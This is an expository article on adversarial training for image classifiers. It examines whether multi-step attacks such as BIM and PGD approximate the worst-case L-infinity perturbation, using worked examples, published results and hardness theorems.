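# Why multi-step attacks such as BIM stand in for the optimal search in L-infinity adversarial training

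## Adversarial training and the attacks used inside it

Adversarial training is a way to make a neural network harder to fool. An image classifier can do well on ordinary photographs and still fail on adversarial examples, which are copies that someone has altered by amounts too small to see. In adversarial training, these examples are generated against the network as it learns, and it trains on them, with their correct labels, in place of some or all of the original images.

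Ideally, adversarial training would use the most damaging alteration of each image within a set limit. Finding it is far too slow for a network of useful size, so practitioners run a short procedure, called an attack, and train on the altered image it returns. The popular attacks take several small steps, and the usual reason for preferring them is that they come closer to the true worst case than one large step does.

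### The box around an image

The limit on the alteration usually applies to each pixel separately. The original image is a list of numbers, x, and the change to it is the perturbation, δ. The L-infinity norm of δ is the largest change in any one coordinate, and the norm ball is the set of all inputs x + δ for which this norm is at most the limit, ε. This ball is a box, which is a square for a picture with two pixels and a 784-dimensional cube for the 28-by-28 handwritten digits of MNIST, a small dataset that many of these experiments use.

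Even a very small box can contain adversarial examples. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed the answer of GoogLeNet, an image classifier from Google, with ε = 0.007, which matches the smallest difference that an 8-bit image can record. They explain this by the way small changes add up across many inputs. Take a linear score w·x with n inputs, whose weights have average magnitude m. Pushing every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign raises the score by εmn. The largest possible change in the score therefore grows in proportion to n, even though the box stays the same width in each coordinate.

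### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss L small, where the loss is a number that is high when the network gives the correct label y a low probability. Adversarial training asks for more. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the demand in the form that most later work uses. For N training examples it reads:

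$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \; \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x_i+\delta,\, y_i)$$

The maximum inside the sum is the inner search, which finds the highest-loss point in the box around one image while the network is held fixed. The minimum outside the sum is training. Because the maximum is taken inside the minimum, the attacker chooses δ with full knowledge of the weights. If training could push the sum close to zero, no perturbation in the box around a training image would fool the network.

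One iteration of training goes as follows.

1. Draw a small batch of images and labels from the training set.
2. For each image, run the attack against the network as it currently stands, and keep the perturbation δ that the attack returns.
3. Compute the loss on the attacked images x + δ with the original labels, and its gradient with respect to the weights.
4. Move the weights a small step against that gradient, then go on to the next batch, where the attack starts afresh on the changed network.

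The third step treats δ as a constant, although the worst δ depends on the weights. This relies on Danskin's theorem, which allows us to differentiate a maximum by finding the point where it occurs and differentiating there. The theorem requires the exact maximum and a smooth function. Mądry and colleagues concede that adversarial training meets neither condition, because their networks have kinks and their attack only approximates the maximum, but they report that the loss on attacked training images still fell steadily. The choice of attack matters so much here because a better inner search seems to bring Danskin's theorem closer to holding, as observed in *From adversarial examples to training robust models*, a chapter of the online tutorial that accompanies Mądry and Kolter's *Adversarial Robustness*.

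Adversarial training recipes differ in how much attacked data they use. Goodfellow and colleagues weighted the losses on clean and attacked images equally. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) attacked 16 of the 32 images in each batch and gave those a relative weight of 0.3 in the loss. Mądry and colleagues replaced every image with its attacked version, as the min-max objective requires.

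### FGSM, BIM and PGD

The fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, is the one-step attack that Goodfellow and colleagues introduced. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which records how the loss responds to a small change in each pixel. Close to x the loss is roughly L(x) + g·δ. Maximising that expression over the box is easy, because each coordinate makes its own contribution: push pixel i up by ε if g_i is positive and down by ε if it is negative. The straight-line approximation then predicts a gain of ε times the sum of the absolute values of g. In a formula:

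$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big)$$

For logistic regression, FGSM finds the exact worst-case perturbation. The loss depends on x only through the linear score, so the gradient has the same signs everywhere in the L-infinity box around x. Goodfellow and colleagues tested FGSM on a logistic regression model that classified handwritten 3s and 7s with 1.6% error. At ε = 0.25, with pixels scaled from 0 to 1, the attack raised the error to 99%. In a deep network, the signs can change within the box, so the corner chosen from the gradient at x may not be the point with the highest loss.

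The basic iterative method, BIM, looks again as it goes. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, took the FGSM step, shrank it to a size α, and repeated it:

$$x_0 = x,\qquad x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\big\{x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x_t,y)\big)\big\}$$

After each step, the clipping function moves any pixel that is more than ε from its original value back to the edge of the box. It also keeps every pixel within the valid range for an image. Torchattacks, a software library of attacks, defaults to ε = 8/255, α = 2/255 and ten steps. With these settings, a pixel whose gradient stays positive is 2, 4, 6 and then 8 units of 1/255 above its original value after the first four steps, and clipping holds it at 8 for the other six. If the gradient turns negative at the sixth step, the pixel moves back to 6, a correction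 that FGSM cannot make because it takes only one step.

Kurakin and colleagues used steps of one unit on the 0-to-255 pixel scale and set the number of steps to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, which gives 10 steps for ε = 8 and 20 for ε = 16. They describe this rule as a heuristic that allows enough steps to reach the edge of the box while keeping the amount of computation manageable.

*Using Single-Step Adversarial Training to Defend Iterative Adversarial Examples* (Liu, Khalil and Khreishah, 2020) introduced the notation BIM(n1, n2) for BIM with n2 steps of size ε/n1. In this notation, the Torchattacks default is BIM(4, 10). The paper's printed equations clip each step to the range from −ε to ε, which has no effect because a step of ε/n1 is already inside that range, and they don't clip the accumulated perturbation. Implemented literally, BIM(10, 30) with ε = 0.3 could move a pixel by 0.9.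 This is much more likely to be a slip of notation than a different attack, since the paper also says that its perturbations stay within the norm ball. The standard form clips the accumulated perturbation, as in the formula above.

PGD, short for projected gradient descent, starts somewhere else. Instead of the original image, the attack that Mądry and colleagues trained against begins at a random point of the box:

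$$x_0 = x + u,\quad u_i \sim \mathrm{Uniform}[-\varepsilon,\varepsilon],\qquad x_{t+1} = \Pi\big(x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x_t,y)\big)\big)$$

Here Π stands for projection, which replaces a point outside the box with the nearest point inside it. For a box, projecting and clipping coordinate by coordinate are the same operation, so BIM and PGD differ only in where they begin. (The formula in the 2017 paper has the gradient at x and not at x_t. That must be a misprint: with the gradient fixed at x, an attack that started from the original image would march straight to the FGSM corner.)

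According to *From adversarial examples to training robust models*, a network trained only on attacks that begin from the same starting point can learn a loss surface that is nearly flat exactly at the training images and steep just beside them. The random start guards against this. Mądry and colleagues consider one random start per image enough during training, because the next pass over the data draws a new one.

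The names BIM and PGD are not used consistently, so a reader has to check the starting point to know which attack a result concerns. Liu and colleagues call the random-start version "Madry". The tutorial chapter has a function with PGD in its name, but its random start is optional and off by default. The chapter's training run leaves it off, so that run is BIM training. The training worked well against the same attack, which at ε = 0.1 produced 71% errors on a normally trained MNIST network and 2.8% on the adversarially trained one.

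| Where the setting appears | ε | Step size | Steps | Start | n1, n2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurakin and colleagues, at ε = 8 | 8 (of 255) | 1 | 10 | original image | 8, 10 |
| Torchattacks, default | 8/255 | 2/255 | 10 | original image | 4, 10 |
| *From adversarial examples to training robust models* | 0.1 | 0.01 | 20 | original image | 10, 20 |
| Mądry and colleagues, MNIST | 0.3 | 0.01 | 40 | random | 30, 40 |
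| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) | 8 (of 255) | 2 | 7 | random | 4, 7 |

Multi-step attacks took time to become the standard choice for training. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin and colleagues tried them on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and found that the extra computation brought no robustness. They wondered whether much larger models were needed. A year later, Mądry and colleagues got better results on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and also found that the size of the network mattered a good deal.

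### What the outcome of an attack proves

An attack returns one point of the box. The highest loss in the box is at least the loss at that point, whatever the attack and however badly it searched:

$$L(\theta, x+\delta_{\text{attack}}, y)\;\le\;\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)$$

So every attack gives a lower bound on the worst-case loss, and the accuracy that remains under an attack is an upper bound on robust accuracy. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly at every point of the box. One misclassified point excludes an image from that share, but a failed attack does not prove that the image belongs in it, because an adversarial example may lie at a point the attack did not test. Both bounds assume that the attack stays in the box, which is one reason the placement of the clipping step matters.

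A stronger attack can lower the upper bound on the same network's robust accuracy. An MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues trained with PGD classified 98.8% of clean test digits correctly. Its accuracy fell to 95.6% under FGSM, 93.2% under PGD with 40 steps, and 89.3% under PGD with 100 steps and 20 random restarts. Its robust accuracy is therefore at most 89.3%, but no set of attacks can determine how far below that it is.

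The same inequality means that adversarial training with FGSM, BIM or PGD minimises a lower bound on the quantity it is supposed to minimise. The bound can be small because the network is robust or because the attack is searching poorly. An upper bound would not have this problem, and some methods compute one by replacing the network with a looser approximation that is easier to analyse. An exact maximum would be better still, but finding it means solving an integer program, an optimisation problem with whole-number variables, with as many variables as the network has hidden units. Training would need a new solution for each image on each pass, so ten passes over MNIST's 60,000 training images would require solving 600,000 integer programs.

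### The claim that BIM is the "best mimic"

The papers that introduced these attacks make only cautious claims about what the attacks find. Kurakin and colleagues described an "approximate worst-case modification" of an image and warned that none of their methods guarantees a misclassification. Mądry and colleagues wrote that one can never be certain that an attack has found the "most adversarial" example.

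Liu and colleagues (2020, section 5.3) give the clearest statement of the bolder view, that among the alternatives to exhaustive search, "the BIM examples are the best mimic of the optimal adversarial examples". Finding the optimal examples would mean searching the entire norm ball, which they say "cannot be achieved". They argue that many small steps can land on a mesh of points throughout the ball, which is a box in L-infinity, whereas a single full-size step reaches only corners and parts of the surface.

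An early form of the idea appears in *Using Intuition from Empirical Properties to Simplify Adversarial Training Defense* (Liu, Khalil and Khreishah, 2019), by the same researchers. They argued that smaller steps give the attacker a better view of the network's decision boundary, and so a stronger example. In their test, which fixed ε and set the step size to ε/N, the accuracy of BIM-trained classifiers fell as the number of steps N rose, then levelled off at about 5 steps on MNIST and 10 on Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing pictures. Because the test compares BIM only with finer BIM, the plateau could mean either that BIM had found the worst point in the box or that every version got stuck at points of similar, lower loss.

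The 2020 paper uses "best" in a narrow sense. The supporting evidence in that section is a drawing of a two-dimensional toy example, with no network or loss, that compares BIM with FGSM and SIM. SIM, the paper's own method, saves computation by taking one BIM-like step per pass over the training data and carrying the result over to the next pass. The drawing does not include PGD, although the paper uses it in its experiments. Taken literally, the claim is that BIM searches more of the box than FGSM does, and more than SIM does in its early passes. This could well be true even if BIM is not close to optimal. Mądry and colleagues made a bolder conjecture about PGD, that attacks using only gradients of the loss will not find much better maxima, but they allowed that isolated points of much higher loss might exist.

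The "optimal" perturbation can be defined in several ways. In the min-max objective, it is the one with the highest loss. The training equations of Liu and colleagues define it as a perturbation that makes the classifier wrong, so every misclassified point in the box is equally optimal. Chan (2020), in *Lecture 35 Max-loss attack and regularized attack*, distinguishes an attack that maximises a gap between class scores within a fixed limit from a minimum-distance attack, which looks for the smallest perturbation that works.

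These definitions can disagree about a single image. BIM and PGD usually climb the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives the correct class. This is a surrogate loss, a smooth replacement for the misclassification error, which is either 0 or 1 and has no useful gradient. Suppose there are three classes. At one point of the box, the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.40 and the others 0.30 each, so it classifies the image correctly with a loss of 0.92. At another point, it gives the correct class 0.45 and a wrong class 0.55, so it misclassifies the image even though the loss is only 0.80. An attack that found the first point instead of the second would do better under the min-max objective but fail under the definition of Liu and colleagues.

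An attack used to measure robust accuracy only has to find a misclassified point in the L-infinity box around the input, so it can work very well without coming near the highest loss in that box. But min-max training requires the point of highest loss because, by Danskin's theorem, that is where the gradient should be taken.

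## Which points of the norm ball each attack can reach

Liu and colleagues illustrate their "best mimic" claim with a drawing of the norm ball for a two-pixel image, which is a square. The optimal search can reach every point in the square. BIM can reach a grid of points, which is denser when the steps are smaller, and FGSM can reach only the corners and some points on the edges. On this view, BIM is the better substitute for an exhaustive search because it can reach more of the square than FGSM can.

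Sofer, Shaked and colleagues (2025) still use this coverage argument in *Unveiling and Mitigating Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Iterative Optimizers*. They write that BIM does not force every entry of the perturbation to have magnitude ε, which allows it to "explore a larger region of the input space" than FGSM. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026) gives a different reason for preferring PGD to FGSM, which is that PGD's repeated updates may bring it to the point of highest loss. This second reason concerns how an attack chooses its path, and it could be true even if the mesh were very sparse.

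### Counting the points

A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers. With ε = 8/255, each number can take 17 values, from 8 units below the original to 8 above, if we ignore the limits at black and white. The ball therefore contains 17^3072 images, or about 10^3780. FGSM moves every number up or down by 8, so it has 2^3072 possible outputs. BIM(4,4) takes four steps of 2 units, which leave each number at −8, −4, 0, 4 or 8 relative to the original. BIM(4,10) takes more steps of the same size, and clipping at the edge of the ball lets it reach −6, −2, 2 and 6 as well.

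| Search | Options per number | Reachable images | Perturbed images examined in one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive | 17 | about 10^3780 | all of them |
| FGSM | 2 | about 10^925 | 1 |
| BIM(4,4) | 5 | about 10^2147 | 4 |
| BIM(4,10) | 9 | about 10^2931 | at most 10 |

(The counts assume that no gradient is exactly zero. Where one is, its sign is zero and the number stays put, which is probably how FGSM gets its dots on the edges of the square.)

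The drawing is geometrically accurate. BIM(4,4) has over 10^1222 times as many possible outputs as FGSM, and they are spread quite evenly. No image in the ball is more than 2/255 from the mesh in any coordinate, whereas the original image is 8/255 from every corner. Even so, the mesh contains only about one in 10^1633 of the images in the ball.

The more serious problem is that these are the outputs BIM could produce across all possible networks. For one network and one image, BIM always ends at the same point. A run of BIM(4,4) produces four of the 10^2147 perturbed images and returns the last one. Whether that image has a high loss depends on how well the gradients guided the attack, which the size of the mesh doesn't measure.

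An attack can reach every point in the box and still be very weak. One example is an attack that returns a single random point from the box without computing a gradient. On a linear loss, its average gain is zero because the increases and decreases cancel out. Yet it can reach every point that exhaustive search can, so ranking attacks by coverage would place it above BIM.

Limited reach can still weaken an attack if it excludes the best points. In *Mind the Box*, Croce and Hein (2021) showed this for the L1 norm, which limits the sum of the changes to all pixels. Two earlier versions of PGD for this norm first projected onto the L1 ball and then clipped to the valid range of pixel values. The result can lie closer to the original image than the limit requires, so the attack cannot reach part of the allowed set. Projecting exactly onto the allowed set gave higher losses and lower accuracies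 in almost all of their tests. For the L-infinity norm, clipping each coordinate is already the exact projection, so this problem does not arise.

### When only the corners matter

FGSM cannot reach the interior of the box, but this is no disadvantage when the loss is linear. The linear approximation behind FGSM is then exact, so no point in the box has a higher loss than the corner it picks. BIM(4,4) passes through interior points but reaches the same corner in four steps. Moving to this corner increases the loss by ε times the L1 norm of the gradient (the sum of its entries' absolute values). *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (2026) uses the same scale for L-infinity attacks.

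*Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization* (Moon, An and Song, 2019) describes FGSM as solving a linear program, which means maximising a linear function under linear constraints. Such a program always has a solution at a corner of the allowed set. The paper describes PGD as solving a new linear program at each step, using the gradient at the current point.

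The highest loss in the box is also at a corner if the loss is convex, meaning that its graph never rises above the line segment between any two points on it. Every point in the box is a weighted average of corners. By convexity, the loss at that point is at most the same weighted average of the corners' losses, so at least one corner has a loss at least as high.

But there are 2^3072 corners, and neither FGSM nor BIM is guaranteed to reach the one with the highest loss. Take a single pixel with ε = 1 and a convex loss equal to the larger of −0.1δ and 2δ − 1. At δ = 0 the gradient is −0.1, so FGSM moves to δ = −1, where the loss is 0.1. BIM ends there too, whatever its step size, because the gradient stays at −0.1 along the way. The loss at δ = 1 is 1. PGD reaches that point from any start above about 0.48, which is roughly a quarter of the interval.

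With more pixels, their effects on the loss also interact. In an example from Moon and colleagues with two pixels and ε = 1, moving one pixel from −1 to +1 raises the loss by 0.57 if the other pixel is at −1, and by 1.43 if it is at +1. Because of such interactions, an attacker can't choose the best sign for each pixel separately, and there are too many combinations to check them all.

The loss of a deep network need not be convex, and some networks classify the corners correctly but fail at points inside the ball. How often the best point is a corner is therefore an empirical question. Moon and colleagues ran PGD until it converged against an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, with ε = 8/255, and plotted the resulting perturbations, which were mostly at the corners. They report similar results on ImageNet but give no percentages.

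"Mostly at the vertices" probably means that most coordinates are at ±ε, a weaker claim than that most perturbations are exact vertices. *Rethinking PGD Attack* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports the share of coordinates at the boundary for attacks on another adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. After seven steps of PGD, it was 86.9%. If that held for a typical image, about 400 of its 3,072 coordinates would still be short of the limit. Seven steps is a short run, so that number could shrink with more steps.

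*How many perturbations break this model?* (2022) considers only corners in its L-infinity analysis, on the grounds that PGD nearly always uses its entire perturbation budget. This doesn't quite justify the restriction, because a single coordinate at ±ε uses the whole L-infinity budget, while a corner needs every coordinate at ±ε. *Square Attack* (2019) contains the more relevant observation that successful L-infinity perturbations usually have ±ε in every component, except where the pixel value reaches black or white.

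Moon and colleagues also tested how much an attacker loses by searching only the corners. Their method starts with large blocks of pixels. It raises one set of blocks by ε and lowers the rest by ε, adding blocks to the set or removing them as it searches. It then splits the blocks and repeats. The method uses only the network's output, not its gradients, so it needs far more evaluations than PGD.

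On 1,000 CIFAR-10 images that the adversarially trained network had classified correctly, the corner search succeeded on 48.0% and 20-step PGD on 47.2%. The difference is about eight images, too few to say much about which attack is stronger, but the corner search did about as well as PGD without using any interior points. On an undefended ImageNet network, the corner search succeeded on 81.3% of images and PGD on 99.5% at ε = 0.01. The rates were much closer at ε = 0.05, at 98.5% and 99.9%. The corner search was limited there to 10,000 evaluations and had no gradients, so its lower success is weak evidence that the best points were inside the box.

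### A worked example with two pixels

A small example makes it possible to check every point that an attack visits. Let ε = 1, let the original image be (0, 0), and let the loss after changing the two pixels by a and b be

$$L(a,b) = a + 0.2\,b - 2\max(0,\; a+b-0.6)$$

Below the line a + b = 0.6, increasing either pixel raises the loss, and the first pixel raises it five times as fast as the second. Above the line, the penalty outweighs this gain, so increasing either pixel lowers the loss. The highest loss in the box is 0.92, at (1, −0.4), where the line meets the right-hand edge.

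At the original image, the loss is 0 and both gradients are positive, so FGSM moves to (1, 1). That point is far beyond the line and has a loss of −1.6, so this "adversarial" image is easier for the network than the original.

BIM with a step of 0.25 moves first to (0.25, 0.25), where the loss is 0.30. Both gradient components are still positive, so it continues to (0.5, 0.5), where the loss is −0.20. This point is across the line, where both components are negative, so BIM steps back to (0.25, 0.25). From then on it alternates between these two points, ending with a loss of 0.30 after an odd number of steps and −0.20 after an even number.

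BIM can do better than FGSM because it recomputes the gradient at each step. If it kept using the gradient signs from the original image, four steps of 0.25 would take it to (1, 1), just as FGSM does. It would then do no better than FGSM, even though its mesh would be as dense as before.

A denser mesh would not bring BIM much closer to the optimum. The two gradients always have the same sign, so both pixels move together and BIM stays on the diagonal whatever its step size. The highest loss on the diagonal is 0.36, at (0.3, 0.3). The mesh of BIM(4,4) also includes (1, −0.5), where the loss is 0.90, but BIM could reach that point only on a different network. Trying the four corners would have worked better than BIM, since the loss at (1, −1) is 0.80.

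The starting point makes a much larger difference. With the same rule and step size but a start at (0.9, −0.9), the first step of 0.25 would push the first pixel past its limit, so clipping holds it at 1 and the attack reaches (1, −0.65), where the loss is 0.87. The second step reaches the optimum at (1, −0.4).

That start was lucky, because with very small steps only about 4.5% of uniformly random starts lead to the optimum. Averaged over all random starts, the attack reaches a loss of 0.36, the same as when it starts from the original image. Random starts help here only if the attacker tries several and keeps the best result.

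Loops like the one in this example also occur in practice. In *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) studied sign steps of a fixed size. They call the attack PGD, but it starts at the original image, so in the terms used here it is BIM. Each step depends only on the current point, so an attack that returns to an earlier point repeats the same loop forever. They could therefore stop as soon as a point recurred without changing the result, which saved up to 96% of the computation.

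All the loops they observed were on the boundary of the ball, though, whereas the loop in the example is in the interior. They suspect that interior loops are rare because most of a high-dimensional box is close to its boundary. In 3,072 dimensions, points whose coordinates are all at most 99% of their limit in magnitude make up only about 4 parts in 10^14 of the volume, compared with about 98% of the area of a two-dimensional square.

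### How much a denser mesh helps

Liu and colleagues' own experiments suggest that the density of reachable points matters little. They attacked normally trained and BIM-trained classifiers on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, using BIM(n, n) with n up to 30. In all six cases, the error rate had nearly levelled off by about n = 5. On CIFAR-10, going from BIM(5,5) to BIM(30,30) multiplies the number of reachable points by about 10^2191 but hardly improves the attack. In their discussion of the drawing, they also concede that a somewhat sparser mesh does not significantly affect the search.

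In another experiment, they fixed the step size at ε/10 on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and ε/7 on CIFAR-10, and recorded the error rate after each of 30 steps. Against the BIM-trained classifiers, the error rate rose steeply until about the tenth step on the first two datasets and the seventh on CIFAR-10, when it reached roughly 80% and 90% of its final value, and then rose slowly. Those are the steps at which a pixel that always moves in the same direction first reaches the edge of the box. Reaching the boundary therefore seems to account for most of the attack's success, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that BIM is strong because it can reach interior points.

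Smaller steps can even make an attack weaker if their number doesn't increase to match. BIM(8,4) has a finer mesh than BIM(4,4), but it can't move any pixel by more than ε/2. A pixel moves even less if its steps change direction. If the signs were as random as coin tosses, ten steps of ε/10 would typically move a pixel only about a third of the way to its limit. *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) reports that some standard step sizes for PGD left the perturbations significantly smaller than ε allowed.

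### What the sign function does

BIM gets stuck in the two-pixel example because of the sign function, even though the loss has a single peak. At the original image the gradient is (1, 0.2), which points mostly along the first pixel, but its sign is (1, 1), which gives both pixels equal weight. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes that in two dimensions a sign step can only go in directions that are multiples of 45°. Unless one component of the gradient is exactly zero, the step must follow one of the four diagonals.

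Suppose the attack adds 0.2 times the raw gradient instead. From (0, 0) it moves to (0.2, 0.04), (0.4, 0.08) and then (0.6, 0.12), which is just over the line. There the gradient is (−1, −1.8), so the next step lowers the second pixel much more than the first and takes the attack to (0.4, −0.24). It never returns to the diagonal. By the ninth step it is at (1, −0.44) with a loss of 0.912, and the tenth step takes it to the optimum.

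L-infinity attacks still use the sign of the gradient because, as Croce and Hein explain, it gives the direction of steepest ascent for this norm, for the same reason that FGSM is exact on a linear loss. The sign also makes the step size easy to choose. Yang and colleagues tried sign steps between 0.2ε and 2ε, but for raw gradients, which can be tiny, they searched multipliers from 1 to more than 30,000.

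Their experiments also show that deleting the sign function from PGD, with no other change, makes the attack weaker. After seven steps against the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, the raw-gradient attack had only 59.1% of the coordinates at the boundary, compared with 86.9% for ordinary PGD, and many had barely moved from zero. The network's accuracy was 44.54% under the raw-gradient attack and 43.19% under PGD.

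Yang and colleagues blame the clipping as well as the small steps. A pixel with a large gradient may try to move far beyond the limit, but clipping brings it back to ε and discards the rest. From then on, the attack has no record that this pixel mattered more than another that only just reached ε. Their alternative, raw gradient descent or RGD, keeps a second, unclipped copy of the perturbation. At each step, it clips this copy to obtain a valid image, computes the gradient there, and adds the raw gradient to the unclipped copy:

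$$\delta_{t+1} = \delta_t + \alpha\,\nabla_x L\big(\theta,\; x+\mathrm{clip}_\varepsilon(\delta_t),\; y\big)$$

The attack outputs only the clipped version of its final perturbation. If a pixel's accumulated perturbation is 3ε, a weak gradient in the opposite direction leaves its clipped value at ε, whereas a PGD step would move it back by the full α.

With 70.6% of its coordinates at the boundary, RGD reduced the network's accuracy to 42.88%, slightly below PGD's 43.19%. So a larger share at the boundary does not by itself make an attack stronger. Yang and colleagues support their account with a theorem for a network with one hidden layer, in which a step can gain more when it changes the perturbation more. But the theorem gives only an upper bound on the gain, and a large step can still gain nothing, as the jump to (1, 1) in the two-pixel example shows.

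RGD's advantage over PGD is small on most networks. Across 19 comparisons on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a version with 100 classes) and ImageNet, with seven steps each, accuracy under RGD was between 0 and 1.15 percentage points lower than under PGD. The gap narrowed as the number of steps increased. Yang and colleagues also gave each attack the starting point that suited it best, a random one for PGD and the original image for RGD, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the sign function.

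Training with RGD produced much larger differences. In six settings on CIFAR-10, it raised accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack by 1.68 to 16.76 points over training with PGD. RGD is barely stronger than PGD as an attack, so finding higher losses probably doesn't explain the whole gain, and something else about the training runs may have contributed.

*Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2023) compares APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, with an attack from outside the PGD family. That attack adapts a general-purpose solver for constrained problems, which chooses its own directions and step lengths and does not need the sign function. Both attacks maximised the margin loss, the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the correct one. On a CIFAR-10 network with ε = 0.03, accuracy was 68.20% under the solver and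 67.71% under APGD. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet with ε = 0.016, the figures were 47.72% and 47.54%.

If sign steps regularly missed adversarial examples the way BIM misses the optimum in the two-pixel example, the solver should have found more of them than APGD. It did not, although it took about ten times as long. The choice of loss mattered far more. When Liang and colleagues switched both attacks to cross-entropy, the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy rose only to 69.44% under APGD but to 88.71% under the solver, close to the 90.81% it scored with no attack.

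## What theory guarantees about multi-step search

On Liang and colleagues' networks, a quite different optimiser found no more adversarial examples than sign steps did. That is encouraging, though both attacks could still fall well short of the highest loss in the box. A mathematical guarantee would rule this out, but the known guarantees for multi-step attacks are much weaker than the phrase "best mimic" suggests, and most need assumptions that ordinary image classifiers violate.

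### Why exact search is hard

Most networks in this field use ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Croce and Hein (2018), in *A randomized gradient-free attack on ReLU networks*, describe how these units split the input space into regions. Each unit stays either on or off throughout a region, so the class scores there are linear functions of the pixels. Finding the smallest L-infinity change that alters the answer within one region is therefore a linear program, which a computer can solve quickly. But the number of regions grows exponentially with the size of the network. One of the networks in their experiments had only 65 hidden units, which allows up to 2^65 on-off patterns, or about 4 × 10^19.

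A cleverer method probably cannot skip nearly all of the regions on every network. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that checking properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so a method that was fast on every network would also give a fast way to solve a huge class of problems that computer scientists believe to be intractable. The proof starts from 3-SAT, the problem of finding values for n true-or-false variables that make every one of m clauses true, where a clause looks like "A or not B or C".

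A short version of the argument fits the box directly. Give each variable one pixel, with 0 for false and 1 for true. All images with pixels between 0 and 1 form a box with ε = 0.5 around a uniformly grey image. Now build a network with the output

$$F(x)=\max\Big(0,\;\sum_{j=1}^{m}\min\big(1,s_j(x)\big)\;-\;m\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min(x_i,\,1-x_i)\;-\;(m-1)\Big)$$

Here s_j adds up the three entries of clause j, counting x_i for a variable and 1 − x_i for its negation. ReLU units can compute all of F. If some assignment makes all m clauses true, F equals 1 at the corresponding image. If none does, at most m − 1 clauses hold at any purely black-and-white image, so F is 0 there. Grey pixels don't raise F, because moving a pixel by t away from black or white adds at most mt to the first sum, and the second sum subtracts mt. A program that always found the highest output in the box would therefore solve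 3-SAT.

Approximate search is no easier on these networks. The maximum of F is either 1 or 0, so a method that always reached even 1% of the maximum would also solve the puzzle. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, proved a related result about the smallest successful perturbation, measured in the L1 norm. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always approximate its size within a factor of 0.99 ln n, where n is the number of neurons. This factor is about 9 for 10,000 neurons.

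The theorems rule out a fast method that works on every network, but they don't show that the search is hard on a network trained to recognise photographs. The weights of F encode a logic puzzle, and there is no particular reason to expect training on images to produce such weights. Croce and Hein's attack searches only a small random sample of regions, yet it matched an exact solver on all 50 digits they tried, on two small networks. The theorems don't establish how close BIM gets to the optimum on the networks people use.

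### What gradient ascent can promise

For a smooth loss, gradient ascent can come close to a stationary point, where no small move inside the box raises the loss to first order. The global maximum is a stationary point, but so are many points with lower loss.

The argument for sign steps is short. Suppose that the gradient never changes by more than β times the distance moved, let g be the gradient at the current point, and let d be the number of pixel values. Away from the edge of the box, a step of size α then satisfies

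$$L(x_{t+1})\;\ge\;L(x_t)+\alpha\,\|g\|_1-\tfrac{1}{2}\,\beta\, d\,\alpha^2$$

The middle term is the gain predicted by the straight-line approximation, and the last term is the most that curvature can reduce it. For CIFAR-10, with d = 3,072 and α = 2/255, the step is certain to help only if the L1 norm of the gradient exceeds about 12β. Smaller steps lower this threshold, so an attack with shrinking steps keeps increasing the loss until it reaches a nearly stationary point. With BIM's fixed step size, the guarantee stops holding earlier.

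The guarantee also fails at kinks, where a ReLU unit switches on or off, because the gradient jumps there and no finite β can bound its rate of change. In the two-pixel example, BIM alternates forever between two points even though the loss has a single peak and only one kink. A single peak therefore doesn't ensure that sign steps converge when the loss isn't smooth.

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, proposed a number that measures how far an attack is from stationary. Their first-order stationary condition, or FOSC, is the largest gain available anywhere in the box if the loss were linear with the current gradient:

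$$c(x_t)=\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}(x'-x_t)\cdot g\;=\;\varepsilon\,\|g\|_1-(x_t-x)\cdot g$$

The formula follows from the reasoning behind FGSM. The best x' is the corner given by the signs of g, where (x' − x)·g equals ε‖g‖₁ for the original image x. The attack has already reached (x_t − x)·g, so the formula subtracts that amount. A value of zero means that every pixel with a nonzero gradient is already at the limit its gradient points towards.

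In the one-pixel example from the previous section, the loss is the larger of −0.1δ and 2δ − 1, with ε = 1. At δ = 0 the gradient is −0.1, so c = 0.1. BIM moves to δ = −1, where the loss is 0.1 and c = 0.1 − (−1)(−0.1) = 0, so the attack has fully converged by this measure. At δ = 1 the gradient is 2 and c is also 0, but the loss is 1. FOSC can't distinguish the two points because both are stationary.

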